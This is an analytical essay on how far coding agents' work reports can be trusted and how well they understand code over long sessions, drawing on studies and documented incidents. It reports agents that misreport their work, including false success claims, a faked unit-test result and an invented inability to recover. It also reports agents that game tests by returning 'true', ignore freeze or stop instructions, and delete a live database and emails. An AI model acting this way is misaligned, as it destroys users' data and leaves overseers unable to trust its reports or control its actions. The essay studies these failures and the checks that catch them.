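The scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test, or one in five, were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, about 72% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim if these were spread at random. Only 37% did, so the unfaithful claims were concentrated in fewer reports than chance would produce. Most reports had no identified problem, while 57 of the 435 had three or more.

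Without the log, a reader would find it hard to tell which kind of report they had. Oderinwale tried to predict whether each run had succeeded from the outcome of the most similar other run. Matching runs by the agents' own descriptions gave an F1 of 0.18, no better than picking a run at random (0.13 to 0.24). Matching them by patterns in the logged actions gave up to 0.35. The logs were more useful for prediction than the descriptions, though even 0.35 is a poor score and the models were old.

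### Do reports get worse as sessions get longer?

Neither of the two studies of work reports answers this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich come closest. They found that the number of actions predicted how much a report left out, but the number of turns in the session didn't. However, doubling the actions from 59 to 118 halves the share that a report with four claims can cover, even if every claim is true. Their measure of whether claims were true failed.

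Yang and colleagues didn't compare reports from short and long sessions, and their collection of admitted cases would be a poor basis for doing so. The language model that originally searched for problems was given up to 5,000 characters of each turn in short sessions but only 500 in very long ones, so it could easily have missed more of the bad reports in long sessions.

The one direct test comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen rather than write code. In *CURA* (2026), 267 of 331 claims that a task was complete were correct, and the share fell steadily as runs got longer. Difficulty may again explain the decline. If an agent always reports success but succeeds in only 90% of short runs and 50% of long ones, the accuracy of its claims will fall from 90% to 50% even though it reports the same way in both.

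A claim of success after a long run is less likely to be true whichever cause is responsible, so the cause makes little difference to someone reading the agent's report. It matters more for judging whether the agent understands its own work. To find out whether a long history makes a coding agent's reports less accurate, researchers would have to check its claims about similar tasks finished early and late in the same sessions.

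## Does the agent understand the code better than its human author?

The obvious way to test whether an agent understands a feature better than its human author is to ask both the same questions about it. A search in late 2026 found no study that did this with an agent deep into a long session. Studies that test people on their own code are also rare. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) looked through a survey of 95 code-comprehension experiments and found none that did so. Any answer therefore has to combine experiments on agents with separate experiments on people doing different tasks.

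### Five kinds of knowledge

Agents and people tend to know different things about a feature, so the table takes one kind of knowledge at a time. It compares an agent that has just spent a long session on the login-key feature with two kinds of human author, the person who wrote the code by hand and the person who accepted the agent's code. The entries are judgements based on indirect evidence.

| Kind of knowledge | Example question | Agent or the person who wrote the code? | Agent or the person who accepted it? |
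|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | What happens if two tabs send the same key eight seconds apart? | Agent, if it runs the code | Agent, if it runs the code |
| Structure | Which functions can retire a key? | Unclear | Probably the agent |
| Reasons for decisions | Why ten seconds and not sixty? | Person | Agent, while the reason is still in its context window |
| Unwritten requirements | Would customers put up with being logged out on every device? | Person | Person |
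| History | Which approaches have already failed? | Agent for this session, person for earlier work | Agent for this session, person for earlier work |

The agent has an advantage in knowing what the code currently does because it can check with little effort. For example, it can send the same key twice and see what the server does. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher at New York University describes agents making about 100 tool calls to compare one pair of long files, which the researcher would never have done by hand. But after one or two careful comparisons, Claude Code tended to write a quick script and stop looking at each case. An agent can also build its mistaken assumptions into its checks, so its advantage is largest when something outside the session, such as an existing test suite, can reveal its errors.

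It is harder to judge whether the agent or the human author better understands the code's structure. The best agent in Sapunov's mapping experiment found about 60% of the links between some 30 files, but no programmer attempted the same task, and newer models may do better. Someone who had written those files by hand would probably know more of the links, though that advantage may disappear on a very large project. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) points out that teams have never needed any one person to understand a whole system, as long as enough people understand enough of it between them.

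Who knows the reason for a decision depends on who made it. If the author chose ten seconds two years ago and left no note, the agent can only offer a plausible guess. Storey argues that people should record their reasons when they make decisions, because the reasons can be impossible to recover later. If the agent chose ten seconds this morning, the reason may still be in its context window, and the person who accepted the code may never have read it. If so, the agent knows something the author doesn't, at least until the harness compacts the session.

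Developers have an advantage over the agent in knowing unwritten requirements, whether they wrote the code themselves or had the agent write it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), based on interviews with 13 junior developers, found that in 12 accounts AI had taken over questions about syntax, libraries and implementation. Questions about project conventions, business rules and architecture still went to senior colleagues. The interviews can't show how well an agent would answer those questions if someone wrote the relevant facts down. But developers learn from customers and colleagues what customers will tolerate, so letting an agent write the code doesn't take that knowledge away.

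### What people know about code that AI wrote

How an agent compares with a person who accepted its code depends on how little that person knows. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

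The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin report 17%), and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions. They think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write the code and then asked questions to understand it averaged 86%. Those groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have scored higher anyway. The quiz also asked about Trio in general, so it measured how well people learned the library rather than how well they knew the program they had just produced.

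Oertel and colleagues tested that more directly, again with a chat assistant. Their 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with help from the model Qwen3-32B. For a third method, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, using a ready-made solution for the third, and asked participants to find them.

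| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chat assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People knew less about code they had produced with AI than about code they had written by hand, but much more than they knew about a stranger's. Writing prompts and checking the answers evidently taught them something. Some of the gap between handwritten and AI-assisted code may reflect memory of the text rather than understanding. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten methods, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted ones. All the programs were small, and the participants had seen them very recently.

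An agent does more of the work than a chat assistant, so its users might know less about the resulting code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools for building a variant of tic-tac-toe on a web page. One was an agent that edited their files, and the other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students using it had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code.

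| Task | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Pick their own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
| Select the functions and page elements in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Explain what a piece of their code was for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first task, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. Yet they predicted the effects of changes about as well as the chatbot users. The prediction questions may have been too easy, as Balepur and colleagues suggest, or the agent users may have learned how the game behaved by playing it. If they learned by playing, people who let an agent write their code lose more knowledge of its structure than of its behaviour.

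All the students then used the limited chatbot to add features to their own program for 20 minutes. The agent users started with more complete programs but did not do much better. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that having better code helped them about as much as understanding it less hurt them.

These results can't be compared directly with an agent's score. The students had to recognise their code from memory, while an agent with the file in its context window could look up the answers, as could a person with the file open. The questions about purpose would allow a fairer comparison because they showed the relevant code. The agent users still did badly on them, but nobody asked the agent the same questions.

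*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied a situation closer to professional work. Ten experienced developers spent up to two hours and 15 minutes using the GitHub Copilot agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The researchers counted how many of 136 tests the code passed and had language models grade the developers' explanations of the first two tasks out of 14.

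One developer passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, admitting, "I didn't really look at any files." An agent would answer almost any question about the code better than this developer. Another developer passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

Four others did well on both measures, passing an average of 104.5 tests and scoring 10.8 out of 14. They spent only 1.5% of their time looking at code, but they watched the agent work and often tried out the application. So a person can accept an agent's code, hardly read it, and still explain it fairly well. The score is somewhat generous, though, because 6 of the 14 points were for describing how the work had gone rather than how the solution worked. With ten people and no control group, the study can't show that watching the agent caused the better explanations.

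These studies make it likely that an agent will sometimes understand a feature, especially its structure, better than the person who accepted the agent's code. But a fresh agent that had read the files would have much the same advantage, so the advantage may not come from the long session.

### Cognitive debt

Developers have begun to call this loss of understanding "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other sources on the subject, and defines cognitive debt as the gap that builds up between what a person or team understands about software and what their work requires them to understand. Influential early sources include Storey's blog, Addy Osmani's article on comprehension debt, Martin Fowler's notes and an entry in a technology guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks.

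Developers have always used libraries they didn't fully understand. Under this definition, not knowing how a library works is a debt only if the work requires that knowledge. The owner of a recipe site may never need to understand the code behind its colour theme if that code never needs to change. Not understanding the login code could matter, though, if a customer reports a stolen key.

Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding and "intent debt" for goals and reasons that nobody recorded. A team can recover some of its lost understanding by reading the code or asking an agent to explain it. But if nobody wrote down the reason for the ten seconds and everyone has forgotten it, neither the team nor the agent can get it from the code.

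The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the time saved in writing code compares with the added difficulty of checking it. Using the assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half. Participants later spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors in that code and missed about one extra error for every three programs. The time saved seems well worth it if the missed error is harmless, but not if it lets a thief stay logged in. The extra checking time and the number of missed errors could also be much greater in a large program, where a person has to understand many connected pieces at once.

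Storey worries that cognitive debt grows unnoticed and cites research in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. The Oertel and Balepur trials are a little more reassuring, because in both, people who said they understood their code better tended to score higher. But in the Oertel trial, 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave their handwritten and AI-assisted code the same rating.

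*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who reported that when using AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. Because these are the developers' own impressions, the survey can't show whether the bugs they find are the ones that matter.

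People can also understand code without having written it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes developers who understood agent-written code because a shared set of written conventions gave it a familiar form. A developer who knows that all time limits are in one settings file can find the ten-second limit without having seen the feature before. This works only if the agent follows the conventions, so someone still has to check that it does.

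### What developers say about long sessions

Developers' accounts of long sessions disagree sharply. They come from people who chose to write about their experience, few of whom measured anything. In *Don't trust large context windows*, Garrit (2026) says the window stops being useful at around 100,000 tokens, whatever its advertised size. Beyond that, he reports, the model starts to forget what he told it minutes earlier. He prefers to open a new session with a specification he has written himself, so that he decides what carries over.

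Several readers who discussed his post on the forum Hacker News in June 2026 reported the opposite experience. One routinely passed 500,000 tokens with Claude Opus, sometimes reaching 800,000, and noticed trouble only around 900,000. Another said some of their best sessions with Claude had reached 700,000 to 800,000. But a third reader saw Opus make basic recall mistakes below 100,000 tokens and tried to stay under 60,000.

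Different models may explain some of this. One commenter found Opus 4.6 unreliable past 200,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 good up to about 350,000 and Fable great beyond 400,000. *Long-Context Isn't the Answer* (Kyle, March 2026) describes a team at the software company HumanLayer that had tried Opus 4.6 with its million-token window and was going back to Opus 4.5. Both models are now several versions old.

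The contents of the context window may matter as well. One developer in the discussion was refactoring a project whose code and documentation took up about 750,000 tokens before the agent changed anything. The developer was pleased with the result and, unusually, had checked it by running performance tests and comparing the new program's output with the old one's. Another started sessions with more than 60,000 tokens of material because otherwise models made local patches without working out what else a change affected. Deliberately loaded code is probably more useful than the same number of tokens of old test output and failed edits.

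This is also the best practical argument that an agent could know a feature better than its author. No person can keep 750,000 tokens of exact text in view while making a change, and someone who hasn't opened the files for months will have forgotten most of the details. An agent can also trace what a change affects without getting bored. These developers said the agent kept doing good work, but none said it understood their project better than they did. Named practitioners who make that claim outright are hard to find, although many admit they no longer know all of their own code.

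Others conclude that a person's knowledge now matters more. The New York University researcher, who worked with agents for about 15 hours a day, mostly using Claude Opus 4.5, estimated that the project would have taken a month without them. But the agents often forgot the written specification. When the researcher told them to remove a certain kind of pattern matching, they left some in place but reported that it was all gone. They often identified the underlying cause of a bug but then chose a superficial fix because the proper one was more work. Once the researcher suggested a better design, they implemented it well.

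Another developer, with more than 15 years' experience, produced at least 50,000 lines of code for an established product in about a month, most of it written by agents. The agents still struggled when he described only the result he wanted. In one case, he needed a Google storage service to accept encryption keys supplied by the customer. Claude Code tried and said the requirements were impossible, Codex also failed, and ChatGPT agreed that it couldn't be done. The developer suspected they were wrong. The next day he had Claude Code build a simpler version without the keys and then add them, which took only a few small changes. He had never used the service before, and estimated that if he had, the job would have taken under an hour instead of a day.

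## Cases in which people relied on an agent's understanding

Most developers who write about long sessions describe their impressions. A few describe acting on what an agent told them, or leaving it in charge of the code, and later finding out whether they were right to do so.

Such cases can show that a failure happens, but not how often. If one in a million of the 13.5 million Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed had ended in a deleted database, there would have been 13 or 14 deletions in a single week. News reports of them would make the problem seem widespread but tell an ordinary user little about their own risk. Success stories are also an unrepresentative sample, because people share triumphs more readily than unremarkable sessions.

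### The database that could be restored

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with the agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, by SaaStr's count, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

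*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report by The Register held in the AI Incident Database, quotes many of the posts Lemkin wrote during the project. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't bring it back. Lemkin assumed that an agent built into Replit would know what Replit could do. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

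Checking Replit's quick-start guide would have raised doubts sooner. The Stack found that it described rollback as undoing database changes. The guide covered the development environment and Lemkin had lost live data, so it didn't fully settle whether rollback would work, but it was a good reason to try. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge the agent's claim if it happened again.

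The agent also wrote that it had panicked and "destroyed months of work in seconds", though Lemkin had been building for about nine days. The same agent was wrong about the rollback, so its confession may be unreliable even though it sounds frank. Most of the false reports that Yang, He and colleagues collected overstated success, but this agent overstated the damage. A user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

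There were earlier warnings. The day before he announced the recovery, Lemkin had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting a unit test, a check on one small piece of code. None of the accounts shows that the length of the work caused any of this, and Replit has had well over a year to improve its agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of the development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect the live data whether or not the agent remembers its instructions. Lemkin's attempts to impose a freeze by instruction kept failing, and on 20 July the agent broke another one seconds after he posted that such freezes couldn't be enforced.

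### The instruction to ask first

The best-known case of a lost instruction involved email rather than coding. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails.

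In an explanation that Willison reproduced, Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She took this as evidence that the agent understood the arrangement, an inference she later called a "rookie mistake". A small inbox may never fill the context window, so those weeks were not evidence that the instruction would survive compaction.

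Compaction can't fully explain what happened. In Yue's screenshot, she asks the agent what it is doing at 6:00 pm, tells it not to at 6:01, and tells it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent keeps issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old is gone. A summary written earlier can't have dropped messages she hadn't yet sent. Perhaps they didn't reach the model mid-run. Yue was unsure of the full cause. She had tried beforehand to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

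She finally ran to the computer and killed the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete them.

A trial on a full-sized copy of the inbox might have exposed the problem, and an account without permission to delete would have kept the agent from deleting anything. The agent responded by saving a rule to its memory that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. That is better than leaving the rule in the conversation, provided the harness reloads the memory after compaction. But the agent still has to obey the rule, and in the email experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the agent sometimes broke the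 constraint even when the summary had kept it.

### Three months without reading the code

HumanLayer, a company founded by Dex Horthy that makes software for working with coding agents, took a larger and more deliberate risk. In *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) says the company went "full lights off" in July 2025, meaning that agents wrote the code and people stopped reading it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, the team supervised the agents lightly for three or four months and left questionable code in place on purpose to see whether the agents could recover from it.

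The bet was that an agent would understand the code well enough to fix whatever went wrong. In the failure Horthy describes, the agent can't solve a problem even after more research and better prompts, and while the site is down, a person has to dig through code that nobody has read for three months.

By then HumanLayer's program had grown to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines. It ran as four processes that exchanged messages through several channels, including what the Agentic AI Foundation calls a "peculiar event bus". In November and December the team threw out the code and started again. In the podcast episode *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* (Heavybit), Horthy said that rebuilding had become easier than repairing everything that was wrong.

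At roughly ten tokens a line, the whole program would be 300,000 or 400,000 tokens, so a current model could read all of it at once. That might well have helped find the bug, but it wouldn't have simplified the design, and anyone checking the agent's diagnosis would still have had to understand four processes and an event bus.

Horthy's account is first-hand and somewhat embarrassing to him, which makes the basic facts easy to believe. His general lesson is less certain. He thinks that even Fable would produce "a ball of spaghetti" if given five features a day for six weeks without steering, but he sells a product built on human planning and admits that no good benchmark can prove his point. Every model accumulated defects in his own trial on SlopCodeBench, but the trial covered only six problems. There was also no comparison team, and people adding features at that speed without reviewing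 them might have made a similar mess.

Within the first few weeks, someone on the team could have run an easy test by trying to write down, without asking an agent, how a message gets from one process to another and why it takes that route. I expect they would have been unable to do this long before the site failed.

### A prototype to throw away

Lalit Maganti found the same problem sooner, by looking for it. Maganti's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* describes how agents helped build syntaqlite, a set of tools for people who write queries for the SQLite database. The work took about 250 hours over three months in early 2026.

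For most of January, Maganti left nearly all the design and coding to Claude Code. The result was a working program that could parse and format queries and had more than 500 tests. Then Maganti reviewed the code in detail and found "complete spaghetti". Some files were several thousand lines long, and Maganti didn't understand large parts of one central component. The tests had been falsely reassuring. Several times, thinking of one new test case had been enough to show that the design of a whole component was wrong.

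Maganti threw the code away and started over, mostly in a different programming language, making all the design decisions and reviewing every change. The first release came out in mid-March. The month spent on the prototype had some value, since it showed that the approach could work and produced many tests that looked reusable. But reading the code earlier would have revealed the problem just as well. In the second attempt, Maganti still lost track of the details several times, and responded by reading new code as soon as the agent had written it.

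Much of the project went well. SQLite's language has more than 400 grammar rules, and each needed similar but slightly different code. Maganti knew what every rule should produce and could check the agent's version in a minute or two. Maganti also had a code editor extension working within an hour, though it would normally have needed a day or two of study first. After a few days away from some part of the project, Maganti would ask the agent to explain it again in as much detail as necessary. The agent did worst on the parts with no clear right answer, and Maganti spent several days in March fixing the interface for other programmers by hand.

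Maganti found the same kind of agent excellent at some parts of a project and harmful at others, depending largely on how quickly Maganti could tell whether the output was right.

### Long runs that paid off

In the clearest successes, people had a fast and independent way to check the agent's work. Willison (2026) describes how a team at Reco used AI to rewrite JSONata, a small language for querying data, in the programming language Go. The first working version took seven hours and $400 worth of tokens. JSONata already had a test suite, so the agent had a target that it hadn't set for itself. The team then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they behaved identically. Because of these checks, the team didn't have to rely on the agent's opinion of its own work.

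Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a similar method on Liquid, a 20-year-old program for generating web pages. An agent tried about 120 possible improvements, one after another, with 974 existing tests to catch mistakes and a benchmark to measure speed. One change prepared the text of every number from 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 small memory operations each time Liquid generated a page. Together the changes made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark. The tool Lütke used keeps its state in a file, so the work didn't depend on keeping everything in one conversation.

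These runs are good evidence that long, lightly supervised work can produce useful results, but weaker evidence that the agent understood the program deeply, because a process that rejects bad changes can make progress even when many of the agent's ideas are bad.

HumanLayer also had a success in the same summer as its failed experiment. Horthy (2025), in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, argued that the models of the time could already accomplish a lot in complex projects. Maio, in *Context is the Only Lever*, reports that the team produced 35,000 lines of code in one seven-hour session, covering two features that the project's maintainers had expected to take a senior engineer three to five days each. Maio credits strict control over what went into the context window. If that is right, the session worked because the team kept the agent's history small, which is nearly the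 opposite of letting it build up understanding.

An impressive long run can also end without any outside check. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, Suiche describes a continuous run of 197 turns that produced about 5,100 lines of a kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel started up on simulated hardware and reported that all its tests had passed. Suiche treats this as proof that a model can generate such a program, and leaves open what else would have to be true before anyone trusted it.

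### Four failures and how to catch them

| Failure | Example | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| A confident false account | Replit's agent said the database was beyond recovery | An independent test |
| A forgotten constraint | Yue's agent deleted email without asking | A rule stored outside the conversation |
| A fixed but wrong idea of what remains to be done | The agent rebuilding delta kept polishing its syntax highlighting | A fresh session |
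| A project nobody can explain | HumanLayer's code, and Maganti's first version | A written explanation by a person |

A test is independent only if the agent can't adjust it. StrongDM, whose agents write code that no person reviews, found that the agents would pass narrow tests by making the program simply return "true". The company now writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and it often stores them outside the codebase. Before the agent starts on the login feature, someone could write a scenario in which two tabs send the same key eight seconds apart and the user stays logged in.

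If breaking a stored rule would do serious harm, it is safer to remove the agent's ability to break it, as Replit did when it separated its databases.

The third failure comes from the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, though Yue's agent, which looped until it had cleared everything old, may also have shown it to some degree. A fresh session helps most with this failure if the user asks it to use the requirements and the code to work out what is missing. If it starts from the old session's to-do list, it may inherit the same wrong priorities.

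A person has to write the explanation, because an agent can produce a fluent one for almost any code. For the login feature, half a page would be enough to explain which functions can retire a key, what happens when a second tab sends an old one, and why the limit is ten seconds. An agent can then compare the page with the code and point out mistakes. If the person responsible can't write the page, they have found a gap in their understanding while the feature still works and there is time to read the code.
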